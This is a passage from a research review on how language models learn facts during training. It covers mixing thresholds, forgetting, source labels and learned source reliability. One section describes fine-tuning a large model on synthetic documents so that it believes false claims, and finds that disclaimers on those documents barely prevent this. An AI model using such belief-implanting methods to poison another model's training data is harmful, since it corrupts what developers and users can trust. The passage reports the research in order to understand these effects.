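When the plateau ends, the model also starts to give confident wrong answers, a form of hallucination. A well-calibrated model would predict the overall frequencies for an unknown name, and its loss would stay at the baseline, which was 5.30 in the example with 200 towns. If it gives a probability of 0.9 to a wrong town and spreads the rest evenly, its loss is about 7.60. Zucchet and colleagues found that the loss on unknown people rose above the baseline just as the model began to learn about the people in its corpus.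 The model was still less confident about unknown people than about people it had seen, so its confidence can distinguish the two groups on average.

### Facts mixed into web text

In real pretraining, lists of facts make up a small part of the corpus. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed biographies of invented people into web text and varied the mixing ratio, the biographies' share of the training tokens. They trained Pythia-type models, mostly from scratch, and counted a fact as learned if the model completed a sentence with exactly the right value.

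With a fixed mixing ratio, small models learned almost nothing about the people, but accuracy rose sharply to more than 60 percent above a certain model size. The ratio had a similar threshold. A 70-million-parameter model trained on text about 320,000 people had near-zero accuracy at ratios from 10 to 25 percent, and its accuracy began to rise steadily only above 30 percent. A 410-million-parameter model trained on text about 1.28 million people had near-zero accuracy at a ratio of 30 percent and 80 percent accuracy at a ratio of 40 percent.

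These runs covered 32 billion tokens, so the models below the threshold might just have needed more training. Gu and colleagues therefore trained the 70-million-parameter model on 16 times as much text at a ratio of 20 percent. The model saw each person about 3,000 times, three times as often as was enough for full capacity in bioS, but its accuracy remained near zero.

The model should have had enough capacity to store the facts. A model of this size can store about 140 million bits, and the facts about the 320,000 people took up about 18 million if the attributes had about as many possible values as in bioS. Gu and colleagues attribute the failure to the other things the model could learn with the same capacity.

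Suppose Ilse's birthplace comes up once in ten million tokens. Storing one bit of it reduces the total loss by one bit per ten million tokens. The same capacity might instead store a pattern in web text that reduces the loss by a tenth of a bit every 100,000 tokens, or ten bits per ten million. Training will then favour the web pattern. Training for longer multiplies both reductions equally, so the web pattern's remains larger. A large enough model can store all the web patterns that reduce the loss more than the birthplace does, and still have capacity left for the birthplace.

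Gu and colleagues turn this into a prediction by assuming that the loss on web text falls with capacity *M* as a power law:

$$L_{\text{web}}(M) = C + A M^{-\alpha}$$

*C* and *A* are constants, and this α is unrelated to the one that describes uneven frequencies. The benefit of one more unit of capacity is the slope of this curve, *A*α*M*<sup>−α−1</sup>. A model should learn a fact when the fact's frequency in the whole corpus exceeds a threshold that falls in the same way:

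$$f_{\text{threshold}} \propto \frac{1}{M^{\alpha+1}}$$

To check this, they trained models of different sizes on web text with 1 percent biographies, in which some of the 10,000 people appeared much more often than others. For each model, they looked for the frequency at which accuracy dropped below 80 percent. The web loss gave an α of 0.283, so the predicted exponent was 1.283. The measured exponent was 1.152. With that exponent, a model ten times as large can learn facts that are about 14 times as rare.

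They found a similar pattern in Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2. Within each family, larger models could reliably answer questions about less popular subjects than smaller ones could, as measured by Wikipedia page views. This is weaker evidence, because page views only approximate how often the training text mentions a fact, and the slope of the relationship between model size and popularity differed between families.

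The theory describes a model that has trained as well as its capacity allows, so it predicts that longer training cannot help below the threshold. In the experiments, longer training helped, but very little. As Gu and colleagues lowered the ratio from 80 to 40 percent, the number of steps needed to reach a given accuracy grew in inverse proportion to the ratio. Below 40 percent, it grew much faster. At 25 percent, the model needed more than 2.9 times as many steps as predicted by a power law fitted to the higher ratios.

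They tested two remedies that make each remaining fact appear more often without increasing the biographies' share of the training data. The simpler one is to delete some people's biographies. With all 1.28 million people included, the 410-million-parameter model learned almost nothing about them even at a ratio of 30 percent, which reduced its general performance by about 2 percent. With a random quarter of the people, it answered 23.5 percent of questions about the full set, close to the maximum of 25 percent. With 56.25 percent of the people it answered 39.8 percent, and with 62.5 percent it scored near zero again. The threshold therefore lay between 720,000 and 800,000 people.

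The other remedy is to restate facts compactly. Gu and colleagues continued training a pretrained model on web text that included Wikipedia biographies, and added short entries with only a name, birth date and occupation. When the entries equaled 10 percent of the biographies' length, the model learned four times as many facts, and at 30 percent it learned 20 times as many. Adding compact entries doesn't require removing anyone's biography, but someone must choose which facts to include. The model might also store the entries without being able to use them in other contexts, as happened with fixed biographies in bioS.

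A small experiment can be misleading near such a threshold, because a larger model may learn most of a dataset from which a small model learns nothing. The thresholds are probably less visible in mixed sources such as Wikipedia, where facts differ in frequency and difficulty, but Gu and colleagues expect them to still apply to individual facts.

### How a law and a threshold fit together

Allen-Zhu and Li found that stored knowledge grows in proportion to model size, whereas Gu and colleagues found that it can stay near zero and then jump as models get larger. The same account of capacity explains both results. When a corpus contains only equally frequent facts, every stored bit reduces the loss by the same amount, so stored knowledge grows steadily with capacity. When the corpus also contains web text that reduces the loss more per bit, the model uses its capacity on that text first. Because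 the facts are equally frequent, they all become worth storing at the same model size.

Facts on the web differ greatly in frequency, and this makes the total smooth again. Suppose the frequency of the *k*-th most common fact is proportional to *k*<sup>−a</sup>, and a model learns every fact above its threshold. The number of facts it learns is then

$$k^* \propto M^{(\alpha+1)/a}$$

A model ten times as large learns about six times as many facts, given the measured exponent of 1.152 and an *a* of 1.5. The total rises smoothly, although each fact has its own threshold. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) applies similar reasoning to factual recall in existing models. Its curves fit well within each model family, but its data cannot confirm the separate assumptions about frequency and model size.

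The distinction between a fact's number of exposures and its share of the training data also explains much of the gap between 100 and 3,000 exposures. In *What the Loss Curve Misses*, Lu and Zhang (2026) trained a 42.5-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of web text with invented biographies. Most learning occurred between about 10 and 100 exposures, or one per 100 million to 10 million tokens. In the long run by Gu and colleagues, facts were rarer despite having more exposures, because the 3,000 exposures were spread over 512 billion tokens, or one per 170 million. The comparison is rough, since the runs also differed in length and model size.

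A large share of the training data is not enough if each fact appears too few times. In bioS, nothing else competed for capacity, yet models stored only half as much after 100 exposures as after 1,000, because they had not finished learning. The plateau also reflects unfinished learning and ends with further training. Below the mixing threshold, however, more training at the same ratio helps very little.

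The number of exposures a model needs also depends on the numerical precision used in training. Lu and Zhang compared ordinary 16-bit training with training in NVFP4, a faster 4-bit format. The 4-bit models needed 1.32 times as many exposures to reach the same recall in a corpus of biographies, and 1.52 times as many in web text. The overall loss differed by only 0.5 percent for the biographies and 2 percent for the web text, because rare facts contribute little to it. Developers who watch only the loss could miss a substantial delay in learning rare facts.

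### Lost facts and hidden facts

Training on other data can make a model stop recalling facts it has learned. When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned their model on new people, performance on the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before the model had learned much about the new ones. Performance fell further when there were more new people. Attention patterns hardly changed, so the lookup mechanism seemed intact. A small network without attention showed the same collapse, which suggests that the feed-forward layers were responsible.

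Facts may remain in the model after a collapse. In *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) divided the possible values of each attribute into two halves. They pretrained a model on two groups of people, group A with values from one half and group B with values from the other, then fine-tuned it only on new people. When the new people's values came from both halves, the model slowly and steadily forgot both groups.

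When all the new values came from group B's half instead, recall of group B changed little, but recall of group A collapsed, then partly recovered, and finally declined slowly. The recovery happened while the model trained only on new people, so most of the facts about group A must have survived the collapse.

Palit and colleagues attribute the collapse to a shift that affects all facts alike. Questions about hometowns resemble one another, so when training makes group B's cities more likely for the new people, it makes them more likely for everyone. The right city for someone in group A may still rank first among group A's cities, but group B's cities now rank above it. As the model learns the new people individually, the shift begins to obscure the differences between them, and further training reduces it. Meanwhile, changes specific to each old fact accumulate and cause the lasting decline.

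A direct test supports this explanation. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the average change from the model's scores for group A, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained. Higher learning rates made the collapse deeper.

They then repeated the experiment with OLMo 2 1B, a model pretrained on ordinary text. When they fine-tuned it on invented people, its recall of known facts collapsed and then partly recovered. When they used real products and their manufacturers, recall did not recover. Their explanation is that the type of product helps predict the manufacturer, so the shared shift remains useful and training never reverses it. In both cases, removing the largest direction of change from each weight matrix restored most of the old facts, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. The two sets of new facts also differed in other ways, and the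 experiment used only one pretrained model.

A shared shift might also explain why the facts that Qwen3-4B could no longer use kept most of their gain in log-probability. O'Neill and colleagues did not test for such a shift, but they did test whether successive updates interfered with one another. They added a penalty that pushed each update into directions the earlier ones had not used, and strict accuracy was only slightly higher, at 46.7 percent with the penalty and 44.4 percent without it.

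Hidden facts can be lost if training continues, and the usual way to protect them is replay, which mixes old text into the new. Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*, divided 120,000 invented people into 100,000 for pretraining and 20,000 for later training. Penalizing changes to important parameters slowed forgetting but did not change the final state. Replay preserved a substantial part of the old knowledge even when old text made up only 10 percent of the total. For the same amount of replay, using one biography of every person from pretraining worked better than using two biographies of half of them.

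Developers often no longer have the old text, but a model can generate some itself. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, found that penalising changes to a model's predictions on this self-generated text almost eliminated forgetting, provided that the model had spare capacity. They used this method to fine-tune two English models of 6 million parameters on Spanish. The model pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter could improve its Spanish without losing English, but the one pretrained on 17,000 tokens per parameter had little spare capacity and lost English as it learned Spanish.

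Self-generated text protected individual facts less well. In the experiments with 120,000 people, a 160-million-parameter model correctly predicted the first token of about 95 percent of attribute values before the later training. After training in which half the text was generated by the model from random snippets, it did so for only 19 percent of the old values. Using the model's attention to choose informative snippets raised this to 56 percent. The results may differ because Marek and colleagues measured general language ability and a few simple tasks, which a modest sample can cover, while a sample of the same size will leave out many of 100,000 people.

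Another way to use a limited amount of old text is to choose when to replay it. *When to Review* (2026) adapts a flashcard algorithm to continued pretraining, replaying most often the examples the model currently predicts badly. On questions about Wikipedia and code, this recovered old knowledge that ordinary continued training had lost, and the model learned at least as much new material.

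## How source labels and disclaimers change what is learned

The experiments on exposure counted how often a fact appears but did not examine the text around it. On the web, the same sentence can appear in an encyclopedia, on a joke site or in an article that quotes it as a common error. Framing is the text around a statement that changes how a reader should take it without changing the statement itself.

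A sentence such as "Ilse Marrow was born in Quenby" can carry three kinds of annotation. An origin label, such as a web address or newspaper name, identifies where the sentence comes from. A reliability label appears mostly with true statements or mostly with false ones, and can be a meaningless string of letters. A disclaimer is a plain-language statement that the sentence is false.

A person who reads the disclaimer will not conclude that Ilse comes from Quenby. Next-token training does not directly teach a model to discount the claim, because the model has to predict "Quenby" at the end of the sentence with or without the disclaimer. A label or disclaimer becomes useful in training when it also helps the model predict other text.

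### Junk text and a one-token label

In most of the bioS experiments, every person appeared often enough for a model to learn about them. Allen-Zhu and Li also mixed such biographies with others they call junk, drawn from a population of 100 million invented people. Junk made up seven-eighths of the training tokens. On average, each person in the junk appeared about once or less, too rarely for the model to learn anything about them. Each person in the useful part still had 100 exposures, so training took eight times as long as it would have without junk.

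In some runs, a special token marked the start of every useful biography. The table shows how much useful knowledge the models stored per parameter, as a share of what they stored after 100 exposures without junk:

| Junk | Exposures per useful person | Without label | With label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1 | – |
| About 100 million people | 100 | 1/20 | 1/2 |
| About 100 million people | 300 | 1/3 | 1 |
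| About 100 million people | 600 | 2/3 | – |
| About 100 million people | 1,000 | about 3/4 | – |
| About 1,000 people | 100 | 1 | – |

Junk that repeated the same facts about only 1,000 people did no harm. The damage came from junk that kept presenting new names and facts. Labelling the useful text removed most of the damage, although the label was a token with no meaning and the model was given no indication that the text after it was worth learning. Labelling the junk instead also worked, so the model needed only some way to distinguish the two.

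The plateau that Zucchet and colleagues described suggests a likelier explanation than competition for capacity, which Gu and colleagues used to explain their mixing thresholds. In a corpus that is mostly junk, looking up a person's name seldom helps to predict the facts, so training does little to develop a lookup mechanism. With the label, the model can look up names where this helps and predict from overall frequencies everywhere else. Competition for capacity fits less well because a model can hardly reduce its loss by storing facts that never recur. The junk experiment did not test the lookup explanation directly.

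Allen-Zhu and Li compare their token to a domain name, such as Wikipedia's, in front of each web document. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put real domain names before every document for the first 90 percent of training and computed the loss only on the document. They left the names out of the last 10 percent so that the model would also work without them. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7 percent on ten benchmarks. A model trained without the names scored 55.7 percent with the same amount of text and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7.

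Gao and colleagues ran each experiment only once, but found gains in models of 600 million to 8 billion parameters and with three web corpora. Replacing each address with a meaningless code made no difference. The addresses therefore seem to help by grouping documents from the same source, much as the special token grouped the useful biographies. Oddly, the labelled model was no better than the ordinary one at predicting held-out text.

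### Labels for the rules of a grammar

Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, studied this puzzle with context-free grammars, where the researcher knows exactly what a label implies. Their generator expands a single starting symbol in five steps. Each step has two alternative sets of rewriting rules, and the generator picks one of them at random for each sequence. By analogy with ordinary language, one set might put the subject before the verb and the other might put it after. This gives 2<sup>5</sup>, or 32, possible grammars.

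The label is the list of choices, such as 0-1-1-0-1. It narrows the 32 grammars down to one but doesn't determine the sequence, because each set still offers several ways to expand a symbol. Higuchi and colleagues also used partial labels that gave only the first choice or the first three. Half of the training sequences began with a label and half with blanks, and the loss never included the label. For a comparison model, all training sequences began with blanks.

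In the main test, the models received the beginning of a sequence without a label and had to complete it. The table shows how often the result was grammatical:

| Choices revealed in training | Prompt of 5 symbols | 10 symbols | 25 symbols | 50 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 83.4% | 81.6% | 83.4% |
| First | 80.2% | 82.0% | 88.4% | 86.0% |
| First three | 7.2% | 88.4% | 87.8% | 85.6% |
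| All five | 0.0% | 74.0% | 83.0% | 82.4% |

Detailed labels made completions of the shortest prompts much worse. With prompts of 25 or 50 symbols, the models trained on partial labels scored about 2 to 7 points higher than the comparison model. Full labels did not clearly help at any prompt length. The test was lenient because it accepted any sequence that the combined rules could produce, even one that mixed alternatives from different grammars.

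Probes on the models' activations showed a similar pattern. Given only five symbols, the models that were trained with three or five choices revealed had almost no information in their activations about which grammar was in use, whereas the comparison model's activations did contain this information. Most of the difference disappeared with 50 or 100 symbols.

Higuchi and colleagues explain this by splitting the prediction into two parts:

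$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_j p(y \mid x, j)\, p(j \mid x)$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* its continuation and *j* the label, which identifies the grammar. The factor *p*(*j* | *x*) is the probability the model assigns to the label given the prompt, and *p*(*y* | *x*, *j*) is the probability it assigns to the continuation given both. Labelled training sequences train the model well to predict from a known grammar but not to infer the grammar, because the label already supplies it. When the label is missing and the prompt is short, the model therefore infers the grammar poorly. A long prompt makes the grammar easy to infer, so the improvement in prediction from labelled training becomes visible.

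The explanation accounts for the pattern in the table, but it may not account for the losses. When tested without labels, all the models had practically the same loss, which Higuchi and colleagues attribute to the two effects cancelling out. But the loss was also nearly the same at each position they measured. At position 5 it was 0.8867 for three of the models and 0.8866 for the fourth, although their completions of five-symbol prompts ranged from 0 to 81 percent correct. It would be surprising if the two effects cancelled so exactly at every position. Small errors that hardly affect the prediction of the next symbol may add up over a whole completion, but the published measurements are not enough to tell whether this happened.

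### Which labels help on web text

The effect of prompt length also appeared on web text. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages, with a label in front of 90 percent of the pages. When five worked examples preceded each test question, the model trained with full web addresses averaged 47.8 percent on nine benchmarks, and a model trained without labels averaged 46.7 percent. Without the examples, the scores were 46.9 and 46.7 percent. Short prompts removed most of the benefit but did not cause the collapse seen in the grammars, perhaps because even a short question in English reveals a good deal about its likely source.

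In the test with worked examples, the model trained with addresses reached the ordinary model's final average score after only 60 billion tokens. But Fan and colleagues could not reproduce the gain that Gao and colleagues reported for their two-stage method, possibly because the data, models and testing software differed. Fan and colleagues' own method mixed labelled and unlabelled documents throughout training.

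Fan and colleagues also tried two other labels, a score for educational quality and a category that combined one of 24 topics with one of 24 formats, but neither sped up training. Adding the quality score to the address cancelled the address's benefit. A follow-up, *Beyond URLs* (2025), found that finer versions of such labels can work as well as addresses, while coarse ones make no noticeable difference. A model can probably recognise a page about cooking from its first line, so the label "cooking" adds little information. A specific site or a precise score may narrow down what follows much further.

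Developers already use such labels in large models. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes training examples that begin with their content type, language, domain and source. At first, the model learned to predict these labels along with the text. Later in training, the developers left the labels out of the loss, assuming the model had by then learned to use them.

Source labels also give users some control over a trained model. Gao and colleagues' model answered 60.9 percent of common-sense questions correctly when the address of a trivia site preceded them, and 53.6 percent when the address was that of 4chan, an anonymous message board known for offensive posts. The questions were the same, so the label affected which learned behaviors the model used. This is different from changing how readily the model accepts claims in new text.

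### Learning which source to trust

*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2024) tests whether a model can learn that one source is more reliable than another and then learn more from that source's new statements. Most of the experiments fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B on questions about 4,000 famous people.

In one study, researchers replaced each person's name with an alias, a random string such as "xyz". A definition linked an alias to a name, as in "Define xyz Cleopatra", but they replaced the word "Define" with one of two tags, each a random six-character string. They then trained the model in two stages.

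The first stage trained the model on definitions that linked aliases to people and, as separate documents, on questions and answers that used the aliases. Definitions with the reliable tag agreed with the answers, so if one said that "xyz" was Cleopatra, the answer to "What did xyz do?" was "Queen". Definitions with the unreliable tag never agreed with the answers. If one linked "abc" to Socrates, the answers about "abc" fitted somebody else.

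The second stage contained only definitions, for new people with new aliases. Some definitions had the reliable tag and others had the unreliable one. The researchers then asked the model about these people, using their aliases. The model answered in line with the definition more often when the definition had the reliable tag.

Recall of the first stage cannot explain the difference, because neither the new aliases nor the people they referred to appeared in it. Pretraining cannot explain it either, since the tags were random strings that changed from run to run. The second stage had no questions, so its loss did not reward the model for treating the tags differently. The loss on the two kinds of definition was nearly identical, so the model had learned to predict both equally well, but the two kinds affected its answers differently. Only the first stage can have caused this. Krasheninnikov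 and colleagues call the effect implicit meta-learning, meaning that ordinary training on some documents changes what the model learns from later ones.

The researchers describe the effect as "small but significant", based on 20 runs. It first became noticeable in a model with a billion parameters and grew with model size. When they asked the model directly for the name behind an alias, it was right less often overall, but the gap between the tags was relatively larger.

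In that direct test, a third tag, which the model had never seen before the second stage, unexpectedly led to better answers than the reliable tag did. On this measure, the model seems to have learned to distrust the unreliable tag rather than to trust the reliable one. The researchers could not explain this result, and the reliable tag did lead to better answers than the third tag when they combined the two stages.

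The tag affected learning only when it predicted whether a definition agreed with the answers. When definitions with either tag agreed with the answers half the time, the model treated both tags alike. As the tags became more informative, the difference in how much the model absorbed definitions with each tag grew. When the reliable tag was right for 95 percent of people and the unreliable tag wrong for 95 percent, the model absorbed false definitions with the reliable tag more than true ones with the unreliable tag, even though the training answers contradicted the false ones.

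Named sources can have a similar effect. In *Taken out of context* (2023), two fictitious news outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, gave conflicting descriptions of invented chatbots. Other examples, which named no source, agreed with one outlet more often than with the other. The fine-tuned model learned to give the more reliable outlet's answers.

### How a tag could change learning

One proposed mechanism concerns gradients, the directions in which training shifts the parameters. In plain gradient descent, a small step of size η that reduces the loss on a definition *d* changes the loss on a question *q* by about

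$$\Delta L_q \approx -\eta\, \nabla L_q \cdot \nabla L_d$$

The product on the right is large when the two gradients point in similar directions, and training on the definition then also improves the answer. If the gradients are at right angles, the model learns the definition as a piece of text and its answers stay the same.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured this alignment during the first stage, using definitions and questions that the model had not yet trained on. The gradients were more closely aligned for definitions with the reliable tag, so the first stage had prepared the model to learn more from definitions with that tag.

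The cause of the alignment is less clear. Training on small batches is known to favour parameter settings where the gradients from different batches agree, and this tendency weakens as batches grow. The effect of the tags also weakened as batches grew, and it practically vanished when each batch contained the whole dataset. But the model's answers got worse on everything at large batch sizes, so this evidence is inconclusive.

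The model may instead store both kinds of definition but learn to retrieve only those with the reliable tag. A linear probe on the activations for a question could not be used to tell which tag had introduced the alias, so the model probably doesn't check the tag when it answers. It might still have learned to retrieve definitions only from where it stores the reliable ones. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes the process more abstractly, as the model inferring that a source is reliable because this would explain the rest of its training data. That account is compatible with either mechanism.

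All but one of these results come from models pretrained on ordinary language, which had already learned about people such as Cleopatra and Socrates. For the exception, Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained a small model of about 19 million parameters (excluding token embeddings) from scratch on a toy corpus in the strict sense. Each alias stood for a number from 0 to 99, and the questions asked whether that number appeared in a list of eight. The effect was weak but statistically very clear. So pretraining on ordinary language isn't necessary for a model to learn which tag marks reliable information, though it may make the effect stronger.

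### Disclaimers on false documents

A model has to learn what a random tag means from the rest of its training data, but a large pretrained model should already understand a disclaimer written in ordinary English. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) found in *Believe It or Not* that this understanding does little to stop a model from learning false claims in its training text.

They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B, a chat model with 70 billion parameters, on 40,000 generated documents that treated a false claim as true, mixed with as many ordinary web pages. Across the study they used 24 claims, ranging from the conceivable, such as a golfer having turned down a move to a rival league, to the egregious, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. Without disclaimers, the model usually accepted the claim, used it in related tasks and defended it when challenged, although egregious claims were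 less robust.

Slocum and colleagues then put a notice at the top of every document saying it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version also identified the false parts. Both notices reduced belief in egregious claims but had little or no effect on the others. A more conspicuous notice, which described the text as a fake document from "Makebelievistan", did no better. Yet the model easily identified these documents as untrustworthy when asked.

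One kind of framing did prevent belief. Slocum and colleagues trained the model on conversations that began with the false claims and an instruction to pretend these were true. When they later removed the instruction, the model no longer accepted the claims. The same instruction at the top of documents reduced belief but did not reliably prevent it. The researchers suggest that a model told to pretend learns the claims as part of a role, without changing its ordinary answers.

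A simpler explanation is that the instruction already contained the false claims, so the model could copy them from there and training put less pressure on it to store them. This can't fully explain the result, because the longer disclaimer also summarised the false account, and the model still learned the more plausible claims as true.

The apparent authority of a source made little difference either. In another set of runs, the researchers rewrote the documents to cite well-known people and institutions, invented ones, or none at all. Belief was about the same in all three cases. Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered belief somewhat on certain tests, but this also made the documents more generic.

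These findings seem to contradict those of Krasheninnikov and colleagues, but the training data differed. In their first stage, a model that used the tags could better predict the answers to other questions. In the runs by Slocum and colleagues, every document about a claim had the same kind of framing and supported the same false account, and no other document in the fine-tuning data corrected it. Using the disclaimer would not have helped the model predict anything. Only what the model had learned in pretraining worked against the claim, strongly for gravity and weakly for golf. Consistent with this, the probability that the original model gave to the false answers predicted belief after fine-tuning well.

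### What a from-scratch test would add

Nobody knows how often disclaimers in a pretrained model's training text preceded false statements, or how much evidence that text contained against each claim. A toy corpus could control both. Suppose the generator again assigns each person one of 200 towns. For half of the people, some documents give a wrong birthplace after a disclaimer, and others give the right one without a disclaimer. For the other half, the corpus gives a birthplace only after a disclaimer. Researchers would then ask the model about people in the second half and check whether it names the disclaimed town.

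In a control corpus, the same disclaimer would precede true and false statements equally often. It would then predict nothing about the other documents, so a model should learn to ignore it. Researchers could vary the share of disclaimed statements that are false to find out how reliable a disclaimer must be before it changes what a model learns. Plausibility would play no part because every town starts out equally likely, but the generator could make some towns rarer to test for the difference that Slocum and colleagues found.

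The number of possible answers would also matter. Learning that Ilse was not born in Quenby leaves 199 towns, which lowers the best achievable loss on her true birthplace only from ln 200 (5.298) to ln 199 (5.293). A model that treats the disclaimed statement as true and confidently predicts Quenby has a much higher loss whenever another document gives the right town. With 200 towns, a model therefore gains from disregarding the statement but almost nothing from learning that it is false. If there were only two towns, knowing that the statement is false would identify the right one, so the model could learn as much from it as from a true statement.

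## Corpora that contain both true and false answers

Most contradictions on the web come without a disclaimer marking the false statement. One page may give Ilse Marrow's birthplace as Quenby and another as Dunmere, in the same style and with equal confidence. If the two towns appear equally often and nothing else in the text helps predict which comes next, next-token training does not favor the true one.

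A model can still come to favour true answers in two ways. The surrounding text may help predict whether a true or a false answer follows, for example because some speakers are usually right or because false statements tend to occur together. Or the true answers may be easier to learn than the false ones, so a model with limited size and training favours them.

Researchers have tested both possibilities with toy corpora, but they mean different things by "true". Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, give each arithmetic operator two interpretations and randomly label one as true. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, define the true answer as the one the generator assigns to a subject, which is also the most frequent one. Only Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression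 Artifact in Language Model Training*, uses answers that are true outside the corpus, which are correct solutions to mathematical problems. The model still receives these solutions only as text that follows certain rules, and it has no other way to check them.

### Speakers who agree with one another

Joshi and colleagues built a corpus of equations, each preceded by a token for its speaker. Each operator has a true reading and a false one. If the true reading is addition and the false one is subtraction, applying the operator to 3 and 2 gives 5 under the true reading and 1 under the false one. Truthful speakers use the true reading with a probability between 0.8 and 1, and untruthful speakers with a probability between 0 and 0.2, so even truthful speakers can give false answers. The model trained on this corpus has four layers, a width of 128 and roughly 800,000 parameters.

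The main test has seven speakers, A to G, and four operators. In the training data, A, B and C use all four operators, while D, E, F and G use only the first three. On those three, D is always untruthful, G is always truthful, and E and F are in between. The test measures how the model completes equations in which D, E, F and G use the fourth operator.

In one condition, A and B are truthful on every operator and C is untruthful on every operator, so the corpus contains a truthful group. In the other condition, A, B and C are each truthful on only two operators, with little overlap. The corpus still includes the true reading of every operator, but a speaker's truthfulness on one operator poorly predicts their truthfulness on the others.

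With a truthful group, the model extended G's truthfulness and D's untruthfulness to the new operator. Without one, it showed no clear pattern, and for G it even favoured the false answer. Joshi and colleagues attribute this to the speaker most similar to G in the training data, who was untruthful on the fourth operator. Copying the most similar speaker would also make the model truthful for G and untruthful for D when there is a truthful group. The experiment therefore shows that models generalise from one speaker to another, but its results can be explained without assuming that models have a concept of truth.

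Linear probes gave a similar result. In a separate experiment with four speakers and 8 to 20 operators, Joshi and colleagues trained a probe to predict, from the model's activations at the equals sign, whether its answer would be true. They trained the probe on half of the operators and tested it on the others. The probe was more accurate when the corpus had a truthful group, whatever the number of operators.

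They also examined whether the model computes only the answer it will give. For the model trained with a truthful group, they trained one probe to find an equation's true answer and another to find the false one, both on the withheld fourth operator. The probes were right 92 to 100 percent of the time for the true answer and 79 to 96 percent for the false one, far more often than control probes for unrelated answers. The probes found both answers whether or not the speaker was truthful, so the model seems to compute both and select the one that matches the speaker.

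The labels "true" and "false" could be swapped without changing the training data. Untruthful speakers agree with one another just as truthful ones do, and nothing in the equations shows which group is right. The speaker tokens also make the task easier than it is on the web, where a model often has to infer the source from the text.

Joshi and colleagues looked for the same kind of grouping in Alpaca, a pretrained model fine-tuned to follow instructions. They fine-tuned it further on true answers to questions that often get false ones, then asked it unrelated questions from the same set. Human judges rated 31.7 percent of its answers truthful before this training and 58.0 percent after it. Training on false answers instead reduced the share to 6.7 percent. The model cannot have learned the answers to the test questions from this training, so it must have learned something more general, which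 may partly be a habit of answering "no", often the correct answer in this set. On a different set of misconceptions, training on true answers raised the score only from 54.2 to 59.4 percent, a gain within the margin of error.

### False statements that occur together

A corpus needs no speaker token if the truth of one statement helps to predict the truth of the next. In the corpus that Ravfogel and colleagues used, each training sequence has four tokens, *x y x′ y′*. The subjects *x* and *x′* could stand for "Ilse's birthplace" and "Odo's employer", and *y* and *y′* are their attributes. With probability ρ, both attributes are the ones the generator has assigned to these subjects. Otherwise, the generator draws both at random from the set of all attributes.

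Suppose a model has memorised every subject's assigned attribute, and *A* is large. If the model ignores the first pair, the best it can do for *y′* is to give the memorised attribute a probability of about ρ and spread the remaining 1 − ρ evenly over all attributes. Its average loss on *y′* is then

$$L_{\text{ignore}} \approx -\rho \ln \rho - (1-\rho)\ln\frac{1-\rho}{|A|} = H(\rho) + (1-\rho)\ln|A|$$

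Here |*A*| is the number of attributes, and *H*(ρ) is the binary entropy, which measures how uncertain it is whether a sequence is true:

$$H(\rho) = -\rho\ln\rho - (1-\rho)\ln(1-\rho)$$

A model can remove this uncertainty by comparing *y* with the attribute it has memorised for *x*. If they match, the sequence is almost certainly true, because a random draw would match only once in |*A*| times. The model can then predict *y′* with near certainty. If they don't match, the sequence is random and the best prediction is an even spread, with a loss of ln |*A*|. The average loss is now

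$$L_{\text{track}} \approx (1-\rho)\ln|A|$$

Keeping track of truth therefore lowers the loss on *y′* by *H*(ρ):

| Share of true sequences, ρ | Reduction in loss | The same in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.500 | 0.72 |
| 0.99 | 0.056 | 0.08 |

The benefit is largest when true and false sequences are equally common. When 99 percent are true, the benefit is less than a tenth as large, because a model that always relies on its memory is seldom wrong.

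### Memorising first, checking later

Ravfogel and colleagues mostly used the hardest of these three settings, with a ρ of 0.99. They trained a one-layer model on 512 subjects and 512 attributes and repeated each experiment with five random seeds. The model learned in two phases. Within about 1,000 batches, it memorised the attributes and predicted them with a probability close to 1, even when the first pair was false. A linear probe began to separate true from false sequences only after about 7,500 batches. At roughly the same time, the model became less confident in its memorised answer after a false pair.

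A higher ρ delayed the second phase, as expected, because tracking truth then has less benefit. The second phase still occurred at a ρ of 0.999 but not at 1, where there are no false sequences and tracking truth has no benefit. A simplified model with fixed attention learned to separate true from false even at a ρ of 1. The fuller model's attention was trained, and without false sequences it learned to ignore the first pair, which may explain the difference.

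In the simplified model, reading *x* adds the memorised attribute to the activations, and reading *y* subtracts the attribute that actually appeared. If the two match, they largely cancel, leaving a shorter vector. Normalisation then rescales all vectors to the same length, so it enlarges shorter vectors more. This also amplifies the signal for the second subject's attribute, so the model predicts that attribute more confidently after a true pair. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that without normalisation, no linear probe could separate true from false pairs in this model.

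They also trained deeper models from scratch on simple English statements, pairing true with true and false with false, and found the same two phases. Because they again chose the pairing themselves, this doesn't show that false statements cluster in ordinary text. To look for such clustering, they used 2,913 news articles in which annotators had marked whether each event happened. Two events from the same article were both marked "certainly false" about twice as often as chance would predict. This is indirect evidence at best, because an article that correctly reports that an event did not happen makes no false statement.

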